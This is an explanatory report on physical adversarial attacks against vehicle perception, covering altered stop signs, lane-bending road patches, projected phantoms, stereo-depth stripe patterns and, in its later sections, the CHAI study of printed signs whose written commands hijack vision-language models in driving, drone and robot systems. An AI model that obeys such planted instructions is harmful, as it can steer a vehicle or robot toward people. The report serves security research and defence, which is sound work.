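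Memory changes what an attack must achieve. Suppose a car stores a sign once it has detected it for t seconds. At speed v, the car covers a distance of v × t in that time. If it can detect a clean sign from distance d, the approach consists of

m = d / (v × t)

segments, and each segment gives the car one chance to store the sign. Let x be the probability that the attack works in any one segment.

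A hiding attack has to work in every segment, since a single lapse lets the car store the real sign. If the segments are independent, it succeeds with probability x^m. An appearing attack has to work in only one segment, because the car will then store a sign that does not exist. It fails only if it fails in all m segments, which has probability (1 − x)^m, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m.

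If x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or 3.1%, and the appearing attack with probability 31/32, or 96.9%. An average over frames would give both attacks a success rate of 50%. The table shows other values of x, also with five segments.

| Success in one segment | Hiding attack on the whole system | Appearing attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
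| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77.4% | over 99.99% |

When x is the same for both attacks, the hiding attack can never have the higher success rate, because x^m is at most x and 1 − (1 − x)^m is at least x. Wang and colleagues prove the same for attacks whose success rate varies along the road.

Real attacks do vary, so the two metrics in the study allow for a different rate at each distance. The researchers divide the approach into n equal ranges and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, written f₁ to fₙ. Each range stands for m/n memory segments, which gives

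SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

for hiding attacks, and

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

for appearing attacks.

Against YOLO v2, the detector it was designed to fool, the RP2 stop sign stayed hidden in nearly all frames from 20 to 30 metres, in 65.4% from 15 to 20 metres, in 23.8% from 10 to 15 metres, in 10.0% from 5 to 10 metres and in 41.8% within 5 metres. The average over the six 5-metre ranges is 56.8%. With one memory segment per range, the hiding metric is the product of the six rates, which is only 0.65%, because the car would almost certainly detect the sign at some point in the last 15 metres. Wang and colleagues average the metric over three road speeds and many possible values of t, and get 6.6%. By the same calculation, Jia's attack falls from 47.5% to 5.2%, and Zhao's from 87.1% to 45.1%.

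The choice of metric can also reverse which attack ranks higher. Zhao and colleagues designed a hiding attack and an appearing attack. The hiding attack looks about three times as effective when judged by frames against the model it was designed for. When memory is taken into account, the hiding attack reaches 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%. Averaged over six research models that the attacks were not designed for, the figures are 12.4% and 64.2%.

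Multiplying the rates assumes that the outcome in each segment is independent of the others. This is doubtful, because the same pattern in the same light may well work, or fail, in every segment. If all segments succeeded or failed together, both kinds of attack would succeed with probability x, so the rates of 3.1% and 96.9% would both become 50%. The real rates probably lie between these two cases, so the formulas may exaggerate the difference between the attacks.

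The hiding metric also does not account for when the car detects the sign. An attack counts as failed even if the car first recognises the stop sign from eight metres away, a distance it covers in 0.7 seconds at 25 mph.

### What memory leaves unexplained

If memory were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool. The results for the five functions look different.

| Function | Remembers signs by position | Attacks that worked |
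|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |

C1 resisted every attack without this kind of memory, so something else must have protected it. The memory did not protect C2, the only car that missed a sign. Four cars are too few to separate the possible causes, and outsiders can't switch the memory off in one car to see what changes.

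The scoring rule slightly complicates the case of C1, because an attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign before passing it. If a brief display was enough, C1 also needed to detect the sign only once, whether or not it kept it in memory afterwards.

Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor. Their main evidence is that the hiding metric averages 12.6% across the three methods and six research models. That is much closer to the 6.67% on the real cars than the frame average of 39.1%. The similarity suggests that memory plays a role, but a low number could have many causes. The simplest alternative is that the cars' models differ too much from the surrogates for most patterns to transfer at all.

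The researchers can only guess why C2's stop-sign function was more vulnerable than many research models. Manufacturers may tune a system to raise few false alarms, which could make real signs easier to hide because the system would need more evidence before reporting one. Long development cycles may also leave older detection models in new cars.

The study's formula implies that the low speed of the test made the attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it. At 5 mph the approach takes about 13 seconds, which gives the car 13 chances to store the sign. An attack that works in 90% of one-second segments would then hide the sign on only about a quarter of approaches. At 25 mph the approach lasts less than three seconds, and the same attack would succeed about three times in four. Some of the patterns that failed on the roof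 might therefore do better on a road, unless motion and vibration weaken them.

All the passes also took place in strong afternoon sun, within a narrow band of measured brightness, so the roof results do not show how C1 to C4 would respond in rain or after dark. In Jia and colleagues' tests on YOLO v5, the hiding attack worked best on sunny days. Its success rate fell to 50% of frames at some distances and angles under cloud, and below 70% at some positions at night. Later software or newer cameras may also respond differently. Wang and colleagues informed all four manufacturers of their findings, so C2's maker has had the chance to change its system.

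These results also don't contradict the tests by Morgulis and colleagues and by McAfee. Those teams made a car read the wrong number, while the roof study tested only whether a car would miss a sign. When a car misreads a speed limit, the effect of its memory depends on whether later readings replace the stored one. If they do, the car displays its last reading, taken from close up; otherwise it displays its first, taken from far away. Wang and colleagues leave open which rule the cars follow.

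### Signs that are not there

The strongest prediction of the memory model is that appearing attacks should be easy, but Wang and colleagues did not try any on their four cars. They mention a 2024 appearing attack that its designers tested on one Tesla model, with one attempt per test.

Ma and colleagues reached their 97% success rate on two production cars in a larger test of this kind in November 2025. One car can't read stop signs, so they mainly used pictures meant to register as a 5 km/h speed limit. They also used one picture on the other car that was meant to register as a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove each car past the picture ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either ahead or off to the side, while a person in the back seat watched the displays. After every pass, they moved the car away from the site until the sign had cleared from its memory.

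Ma and colleagues' success rate, measured as a share of passes, is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as expected if the car's memory helps their type of attack. But the two studies differ in much more than the type of attack. Ma and colleagues used a newer method, different target signs and different test conditions. On sunny days, their speed limit picture had already fooled a research detector in 97.7% of frames. An attack that works in nearly every frame doesn't need the car's memory, so its success can't show that memory helped.

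Testing the stop-sign picture on the production cars at night would have been more revealing. At night, the picture fooled the research detector in only 47.8% of frames, but with five memory segments the formula gives a success rate of 96%. Ma and colleagues argue that memory could raise the rate to 100% for the whole system. They did not check this on the production cars, which they tested only in daylight and without the stop-sign picture.

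They acknowledge that two systems and two types of sign are a narrow basis for general claims. The study is also not an independent replication, because Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both projects. The pictures are more conspicuous than the idea of a disguised sign suggests. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took them for real traffic signs, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

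Some later work has gone back to research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied RP2 to a real speed limit sign and photographed it from less than five metres. Four ordinary networks misread it in 10 of 16 cases, and a training method meant to make them more robust cut this to 4 of 16. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed a display of infrared lights in front of real signs and tested two sign classifiers. From 5 to 20 metres, both always read the 30 km/h sign correctly with the lights off, but with the lights on, the attack succeeded in most tests of that sign.

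## Can posters and markings fool a car without touching a sign?

Besides reading signs, a car uses its cameras to follow the lane, to detect people and vehicles and, in some designs, to measure distances. An image on the road surface, on a billboard or on the back of a van can interfere with each of these functions while every traffic sign stays as it was. (Posters with written commands are a separate problem for models that read text while deciding how to drive, as Ismail (2026) explains in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*.)

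### Stickers and patches that bend the lane

Automated lane centring keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A network finds the lane lines in the front camera's image. The software fits a curve to each line, plots a path halfway between them and steers along it. The driver has to keep watching and take over if this goes wrong.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a test in which stickers on the road made a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, enter the lane for oncoming traffic. Business Insider reported that the team tried two approaches, blurring a real lane line and adding a false one. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the team first concluded that the lane recognition had "good robustness", presumably because Tesla trains it on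 many broken or partly hidden lines. That tolerance may also have been the weakness, since a system that recognizes lane lines from fragments can mistake three small stickers for a line.

The stickers imitated a lane line, so this attack was closer to a forgery than to a computed pattern. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that it worked on a road without lane lines, where lane centring is not meant to be used. Keen Lab did not give the number of trials in its public statement, so we know that Autopilot reacted to the stickers but not how reliably. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes.

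Sato and colleagues examined whether a patch on the road could steer a car out of its lane before the driver had time to react. The patch had a computed grey pattern that looked like dirt, and it left the real lane lines visible. Their target was OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance product that owners can add to more than 80 car models, and they had full access to its network. They counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time to a hazard. This meant drifting sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road.

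An error in a single camera frame barely moves the car, because the car limits how fast the steering can turn. In OpenPilot, the limit was 0.25 degrees per hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees before the next frame. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. If the error persists, the steering angle keeps growing and the sideways shift grows roughly with the cube of the time, so an error that lasts twice as long moves the car about eight times as far.

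The pattern therefore has to work in frame after frame, and each success moves the car, so the camera views the patch from a different position. Sato and colleagues simulated this drift while computing the pattern so that it would work from the positions a drifting car would reach. The attack succeeded in every scenario with the longest patches (36 metres) and in 66.25% of scenarios with the shortest (12 metres). When they instead computed the pattern by averaging over random views of one frame, much as in the stop-sign work, the rates fell to 50% for the longest patches and zero for the shortest.

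They ran four kinds of test:

| Test | Patch | Car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Added digitally | Simulated movement | Left the lane in 97.5% to 100% of 80 scenarios |
| Miniature road, scale 1:12 | Printed on paper | None, only a fixed camera | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | Added digitally | Simulated | Hit a barrier or a truck in all 360 runs |
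| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | None; software injected the false lane | Real | Hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in 10 of 10 runs, and in 0 of 10 without the attack |

None of these tests combined a printed patch with a moving car. The miniature-road test suggests that a printed patch can change the steering command, and the Camry test suggests that a false lane can lead to a collision. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the whole sequence, citing safety and their lack of access to a private test track.

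In the recorded drives, the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. A driver who reacts only when the car starts to drift would usually be too late, which weakens Tesla's argument about overriding the system. A driver who distrusts the patch on sight could still take over in time, but in a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% chose to do so before the attack took effect, even with the most visible of three versions.

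The Camry's own safety features did not help much. Its automatic emergency braking never engaged. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and the lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same false lane.

It is uncertain how far this applies to other cars. Patterns computed for one version of OpenPilot's network worked on other versions 63% of the time on average, but Sato and colleagues could not test the systems of Tesla or General Motors. The patches were also wider than a lane. False lane lines need much less material, though on roads that already had lines they succeeded in only 2.5% of scenarios at 12 metres and 53.75% at 36 metres. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021), by some of the same researchers, still treats drawn lines as the more serious weakness because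 they are much easier to put down.

### Pictures that count as objects

A picture of a pedestrian can also make a car react as it would to a real one. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) calls such a picture a phantom if a projector or screen displays it and a car treats it as the real object. Like a copied face, a phantom works because it looks like the real thing, so making one requires no knowledge of the car's model.

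The researchers tested two commercial systems, Tesla's Autopilot in a Model X and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver. On a closed road, the Tesla braked from 18 mph to 14 mph for a pedestrian projected onto the surface. Projected lane lines made it veer towards the oncoming lane, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The Mobileye device reported a wrong speed limit after the researchers projected a road sign. These first tests took place at night, when the projections were visible.

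Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe a later test in *Demo*. They put a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a digital billboard, and played a fast-food advertisement with a stop sign inserted for half a second. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the road. They don't say how many runs they made, and a television in the car's path is better placed to fool the car than a billboard beside a highway.

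To test how briefly such an image can appear and still be detected, the researchers flashed stop signs onto a screen two metres in front of the Tesla. The car detected every sign shown for longer than 0.416 seconds. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article republished by Ben-Gurion University, gives about the same figure and adds that an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye. The team's project page, however, says the Tesla stopped for a sign shown for an eighth of a second. The roughly half-second figure is safer to use for the Tesla because it comes from the written account of the billboard test.

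At 18 mph, a car travels only about four metres in half a second. The Tesla stopped for the image, although a majority vote over several seconds of frames, like the one Lu and colleagues proposed for stop signs, would have discarded it. This fits the earlier calculation in which an appearing attack has to succeed only once, but the test doesn't show how the car stored or confirmed what it had detected.

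The Model X also carried radar and ultrasonic sensors, which had no solid object to detect. Nassi and colleagues, who are outside Tesla, suspect that the company let the camera decide in such cases because it was "better safe than sorry". They did not test cars with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

Neither maker accepted that it had a security flaw. Mobileye told the researchers that its system had seen an image of a street sign and that "this is good enough". This is a better answer for signs than for people, because a system could reject a projected pedestrian for being flat, but real road signs are flat too.

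Tesla at first declined to comment because some of the early work used an experimental stop-sign function and a modified configuration. The researchers left that demonstration out of their first paper and said the changes had not affected the braking or the steering. In 2020 Tesla added that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that many people don't use it that way. Attention would also help less against sudden braking than against a slow drift, because the car has already slowed by the time the driver understands why.

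Nassi and colleagues proposed a defense that needs only the camera. Four small networks use a detected object's light, context, surface and apparent depth to judge whether it is real. When the researchers added this check to seven road-sign detectors, the phantoms' success rate fell from 81.2–99.7% to 0.01%. These results are for research models, and a carmaker would also have to consider how often the check might dismiss a real sign.

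Advertisements can mislead a detector even when nobody intends it. The same team found that Faster R-CNN, the research detector from the stop-sign studies, marked photographs of people in advertisements as real pedestrians. A production car might not brake for them, because it may also check whether the supposed pedestrian is on the road, or whether its position changes plausibly as the car moves.

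*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) mentions earlier work on a billboard pattern computed to cause errors in the steering angle. Such a pattern suits networks that turn a picture directly into a steering angle. Lane-centring systems like OpenPilot work in separate steps, so Sato and colleagues targeted the shape of the lane instead.

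### Stripes that change the measured distance

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side. A point in the scene appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and the shift between them, called the disparity, is larger for nearer points. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the formula

Z = f × B / d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the baseline (the distance between the cameras) and d the disparity in pixels.

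*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 metres as common in self-driving systems. With those values, if the back of a van appears 30 pixels further left in one picture than in the other, the van is 1,000 × 0.3 / 30 = 10 metres away. A disparity of 10 pixels would put it at 30 metres.

A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance more at long range. Measuring 31 pixels instead of 30 changes the estimate from 10 to 9.7 metres, but measuring 11 instead of 10 changes it from 30 to 27.3 metres. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), precision falls with the square of the distance.

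To find the disparity, the software takes a small piece of the left picture and compares it with pieces along the same row of the right picture. It chooses the shift at which the two pieces differ least. This works well if the piece contains something distinctive, such as a number plate or a scratch.

Now suppose the back of the van has black and white vertical stripes of equal width, and the pattern repeats every 10 pixels in both pictures. Black counts as 0 and white as 1. The true disparity is still 30.

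| Shift tested (pixels) | Average difference | Distance implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 15 m |
| 25 | 1 | 12 m |
| 30 | 0 | 10 m |
| 35 | 1 | 8.6 m |
| 40 | 0 | 7.5 m |

Black stripes meet white ones at shifts of 25 and 35 pixels, but the stripes line up perfectly at 20, 30 and 40, so the software can't tell from the stripes alone which of those three is right. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this ambiguity as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where C is the difference at pixel x for a shift of d, s is the length of one repetition and n is any whole number. If the software picks 40, it places the van at 7.5 metres and the car may brake for no reason. If it picks 20, it places the van at 15 metres and the car may brake too late.

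In practice, the edges of the van and the objects around it often give the car enough information to estimate the distance correctly. *DepthVanish* reports that a patch with a simple repeated pattern, placed seven metres away, produced a reading of 7.1 metres. Its attack therefore uses a more elaborate, computed pattern.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers led by the university's Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in trained models, and report that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough.

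This can be reconciled with the reading of 7.1 metres because the two projects used different patterns and systems, and a repeated pattern makes a false match possible but not certain. The university team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The university's account doesn't include error sizes or success rates, identify any car on sale that reacted, or make clear whether a moving car braked. The team is due to present the study at a computer security conference in November 2026.

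Rampazzi stresses that a striped fence or any other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Her team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and also modified the trained models. This addresses the cause more directly than adding pictures of stripes to the training data, which might not cover a new fence.

Attackers can also compute patterns for the opposite purpose, to make an obstacle disappear from the distance map. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a texture that makes it blend into the background. The paper reports that, in tests using simulations and real stereo pictures, the texture caused a driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. The patch study that supplied the baseline above included a physical test in which a ground vehicle with two cameras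 approached printed patches and stopped two metres away. Both studies attacked research models.

### The wall painted as a road

In March 2025 the American YouTuber Mark Rober published a video in which a Tesla Model Y drove, without braking, through a wall painted to look like the road and sky behind it. George (2025) reported in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* that a Lexus test vehicle with lidar from Luminar stopped in front of the same wall.

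The Express Tribune (2025) reported that some critics complained that Rober had never engaged Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, and that no driving system was active when the car hit the wall. Others noted that Autopilot seemed to be off in parts of the video, that Rober had used several takes and that Luminar had promoted the result. Electrek countered that Autopilot had been active and had switched itself off less than a second before the crash. If so, the late switch-off hardly excuses Autopilot, because the car needed to start braking earlier to stop before the wall. But the video tested Autopilot, so its result can't be applied to Full Self-Driving.

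Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving engaged. According to InsideEVs, a Model Y with Tesla's older computer never detected his wall, and the driver had to brake on every attempt. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped by itself. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions the objection that the light was different for the Cybertruck, so the newer equipment may not fully explain the result. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classifies Rober's crash as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody was hurt and only a test object was damaged.

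The painted wall hides an obstacle by showing what a camera would capture if the obstacle were not there, and from the right position it could fool a person too. It contains no adversarial pattern, so nobody had to calculate one against Tesla's network.

Measuring distances can reveal that the road is painted on a wall. To a pair of cameras facing the wall, the painted horizon and tarmac have the same disparity because both are on one flat surface. A single moving camera can also provide a clue. As the car approaches, everything on the wall grows in the image at the same rate, whereas on a real road distant trees hardly grow while the nearby surface moves past quickly. The Cybertruck may have used such a clue, or it may have had a better view of the wall's edges.

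## Can words on a poster give orders to a car that uses a language model?

Some experimental driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Such a model can read a poster and may treat the words as an instruction, so the car can go wrong even when it detects everything correctly. A painted wall or a striped van, by contrast, makes a car misjudge what is in front of it.

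### Why a driving system would read at all

Suppose workers close a road and put up a handwritten detour sign. A sign classifier has no label for it, and its developers can't easily train it for such cases because recorded traffic contains few of them. A vision-language model has learned from a much wider range of pictures and text, so it may be able to read the sign, connect it with the barrier behind it and answer that the car should turn right. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of scene understanding and common sense as reasons for using such models in cars, drones and robots.

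DriveLM, the research system used in the driving tests, gives its model six pictures, three facing forwards and three backwards, along with questions about what is in the scene, what other road users will do and what the car should do. The answer to the last question is a broad action such as "brake" or "turn left".

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, write the general process as

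A = f((p, u), v)

where f is the model, p the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), u the user's request, v the camera picture and A the resulting plan. The attacker can't change p or u, but can put a sign in the scene and so change v. Some signs ought to overrule the user, for example when a driver asks to go straight on and a board warns that the bridge is closed. But a picture doesn't record who put up a sign or with what authority, so the model has no dependable way to tell a genuine order from a false one.

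Chatbots have the same weakness, called prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), researchers had treated it as a purely digital problem until the CHAI project put such text on signs and posters.

A written command can change what a model decides to do without changing what it recognises, unlike the stickers on the 2017 stop sign, which caused the sign to be mislabelled. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes a DriveLM example in which the model first braked to avoid a collision. When the researchers added a sign with an instruction to turn left, the model chose to turn left, although it still recognised the pedestrians crossing the road.

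People can also read the sign, which makes the attack easier to notice than a computed pattern. That protection is limited, because passers-by may not understand a sign in a foreign language. Burbano and colleagues also got signs to work in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

### Searching for the right words

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where "embodied" means that the model controls a machine. The study came out in October 2025, and a revised version was presented at a security conference in 2026. CHAI is a black-box attack, but it assumes that the attacker can place a sign in the camera's view, knows the system's task or prompt, and can submit pictures and see the answers. One of the two target models was GPT-4o, which anyone could query online. A carmaker's own model and prompt would be harder to access.

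The search has two stages. First, another language model proposes short phrases, learns which ones worked on the target and builds up a list. An optimisation program then searches for a combination of wording and sign appearance that works in many pictures. UC Santa Cruz reports that the wording matters most, but appearance can decide whether an attack succeeds. The team does not fully understand why.

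As with printed patterns, signs designed for several pictures at once work better in new pictures than signs designed for just one. In the drone-landing test, signs designed for a single picture fooled GPT-4o in 84.4% of those pictures but in only 48.4% of new ones. Signs designed for several pictures fooled it in 68.1% of the pictures used to design them and 71.4% of new ones.

The researchers also tried a conventional adversarial pattern on the landing task, using a third model, LLaVA, whose weights they could see. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture worked 10% of the time, and one covering 64% worked 40% of the time. The comparison is rough because the target model was different, but it suggests that words can have a much larger effect than a computed pattern of practical size.

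### What the signs did to cars, drones and a robot

The researchers tested four systems:

- **DriveLM** received photographs of real streets in which a wrong action could cause a collision. The researchers added the signs digitally.
- **The landing drone** had to choose between two simulated rooftops, one empty and one crowded, with the sign on the crowded one.
- **CloudTrack**, a system with which drones find and follow a described object, had to look for a police car. The sign was on a civilian car.
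- **The robotic vehicle**, a small car in the corridors of a university building, faced another robot blocking its way. The printed sign was either on that robot or beside it.

The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows come from pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs. InternVL is InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model whose weights are public.

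| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign matter because these models make mistakes even when there is no sign. On DriveLM, InternVL gave the attacker's answer for a third of the pictures without a sign. Adding the sign raised that rate by 18 percentage points, but both figures have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the evidence of an effect is weak. For GPT-4o the rise was 80 points, far outside the margins of error.

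Burbano and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read signs can make this attack easier, unless the model also gets better at judging which signs to follow. Two models, both from 2024, are too few to establish a trend.

Press reports give different success rates for the same tasks. The university's figures of 81.8% for DriveLM, 95.5% for CloudTrack and 68.1% for drone landing come from the pictures used to design the signs. The landing rate on new pictures was 71.4%, a difference well within the margins of six to seven points. The CloudTrack rate on new pictures was also 95.5% in the earlier version of the study, but 91.0% in the conference presentation.

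The Decoder also reports a 92% rate for drone landing, which comes from a flight simulator where the drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris in 92% of runs when there was one. This test comes closest to measuring system-level success because it counts where the drone ended up. Every run used the same pair of roofs and the same flight path, so the result is weak evidence for what would happen in other places.

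The robot tests used paper signs, a real camera and varying light. GPT-4o mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision in its written explanations, yet still ordered the robot to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. A model's explanation may not accurately describe what produced its answer. The rates in the table appear to be based on answers to photographs rather than on collisions.

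As with altered traffic signs, the rate per picture doesn't tell us how often a car would act on the attack. If a car moved off only after five matching answers in a row, DriveLM's 81.9% would fall to 37%, assuming the answers were independent. It would fall less if similar pictures tended to get the same answer.

### Text that blends into the scene

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method designed to make the text look as if it belongs in the scene. Given a picture and a question about it, a language model picks a plausible wrong answer and a surface where writing would look normal. An image generator then adds the words. The goal is to make the targeted model answer the question wrongly, whereas CHAI is meant to change what a machine does.

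On a set of questions about driving scenes, the method's success rate against GPT-4o was 73.4%. The rate was 47.1% without any added text, presumably because it includes ordinary wrong answers, so the text accounts for about 26 points. Simply putting a wrong answer in the middle of the picture raised the rate to only 50.9%. The method was much less effective on questions about which object was in a picture, where it raised the rate from 0.2% to 7.8%.

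Cao and colleagues had ChatGPT score how natural the text looked. The driving pictures got 5.4 out of 10, better than the simpler methods but still quite noticeable. The researchers also printed some of the text, put it up in real scenes and photographed it. They present four successful cases, which show that the method can work when the text is printed but not how often it does.

CHAI's advantage over SceneTAP varied by task. On the landing task with GPT-4o, the success rates were 68.1% for CHAI and 6.25% for SceneTAP, which is the basis for The Decoder's description of CHAI as up to ten times more effective. On DriveLM with the same model, the rates were 81.8% and 55.7%, a ratio of about one and a half. The CHAI team ran the comparison itself and had to adapt SceneTAP to tasks it was not designed for. SceneTAP also fits its text to one particular picture, which a roadside attacker could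 rarely do because the camera's exact view is unknown in advance.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later removed another of the attacker's advantages: the attacker knows at most the name of the model or system and can't query it or see the user's request. The researchers choose the text beforehand by testing how well models in general read and follow it. Across ten models, they report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulations and over 80% on a small ground vehicle with a camera. Keeping the prompt secret is therefore unlikely to be enough protection.

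Text can also do harm without changing the model's decision. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines writing that makes a robot's model reason for longer than it needs to. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 metres every second, so even a correct decision to brake could come too late.

### When models ignore the sign

Chang and colleagues found that models obeyed text in pictures much less often. They gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a user's task and a picture containing text that conflicted with the task. The models could read the text well but often made little use of it, and signs influenced fewer than 10% of decisions.

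This doesn't necessarily contradict CHAI. A user's explicit request gives the model an instruction that competes with the attack, whereas CHAI's driving test only asked what the car should do. Chang and colleagues' basic attack also used plain text, without CHAI's long search for effective wording and colours, and The Decoder notes that simple signs often failed in the CHAI tests too. Chang and colleagues' main test sets were 250 image-editing cases and 100 household-robot cases, so the low figure may not apply to roads.

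A model that ignores all signs is also a concern. In Chang and colleagues' tests, models also missed genuine warnings, such as a notice that a microwave was out of order. Models with better spatial perception used signs more, but they followed misleading ones more readily than helpful ones. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), a study of how font size, blur, rotation and contrast affect such attacks, notes that vulnerability varies substantially between models.

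### Defences that still let the car read

The simplest defence is to remove or blur all text before the picture reaches the model. But Burbano and colleagues point out that a car needs to read stop signs, and that someone has to decide which signs are legitimate. A map of approved signs would help with permanent signs but not with a temporary detour, which is the kind of situation that makes a vision-language model attractive. Training the model to ignore written commands has the same problem. Chang and colleagues tested six existing defences and found that all six caused severe losses of useful signs.

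Chang and colleagues' own defence has the system assess whether visual information is reliable before it makes a plan, instead of letting one model read a sign and act on it in a single step. The assessment has to take the surroundings into account, because "turn right" might direct a car around a roadblock, point to a car park or lead it off a cliff. They report that the defence kept more than 95% of helpful signs, cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%, and worked on a physical system.

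A road would be a harder test because genuine signs far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a car passes 1,000 genuine written instructions and one false one. A system that keeps 95% of the genuine instructions would discard 50 of them and have a 97% chance of stopping the false one. A conventional sign reader running alongside could recover the standard signs among those 50, but probably not the handwritten detour signs.

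The defence also uses randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and combines the answers. This can guarantee that small enough changes to the pixels will not alter the result. A new poster with large letters is a large change, so the guarantee helps more against faint computed patterns than against readable commands.

Another option is to check the proposed action instead of the sign. In the DriveLM and robot examples, the model recognised the pedestrians or the obstacle and still chose a dangerous action. A separate rule could stop the car from moving towards a detected person, whatever the language model answers. This rule would depend on the detector finding the person, and it would not prevent a false detour down an empty road. UC Santa Cruz lists checking instructions against a robot's mission and safety as future work, along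 with authenticating written instructions, so the CHAI results include no success rate for either.

### How close this is to cars on the road

None of these attacks involved a car on sale. DriveLM is a research system that answered questions about photographs, and the robots were small and slow. The production cars in the earlier tests recognise only a short list of signs, so a poster ordering them to proceed would have no effect, though a copied speed limit sign might still fool them.

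Ling and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the need to respond in real time currently limits the use of vision-language models in safety-critical control. They describe a supporting role in which the model summarises a road scene or answers questions about it. A false sign could then mislead whoever reads the summary without affecting the steering. But they were writing generally and from outside the car industry, so their remark doesn't rule out that a particular manufacturer gives its model more influence.

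The risk to a car depends on whether the model's answer can change the planned path and whether separate braking or sensor checks can overrule that answer. A model that only suggests a route around roadworks exposes the car less than one that decides when to drive across a pedestrian crossing. Applying CHAI's success rates to a particular car requires knowing what its model does.

Research has already moved on to full-size cars. In *DrivingBench* (2026), published in September, vision-language models drove a Toyota Corolla through a car park marked out with small cones. The models controlled the car through software tools and were judged mainly on how far they got without hitting anything or leaving the course. Alvaro Cardenas, a leader of the CHAI project, told UC Santa Cruz that he expects such models to play a major role in future robots and vehicles.

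## When does a fooled camera lead to a crash, and what prevents it?

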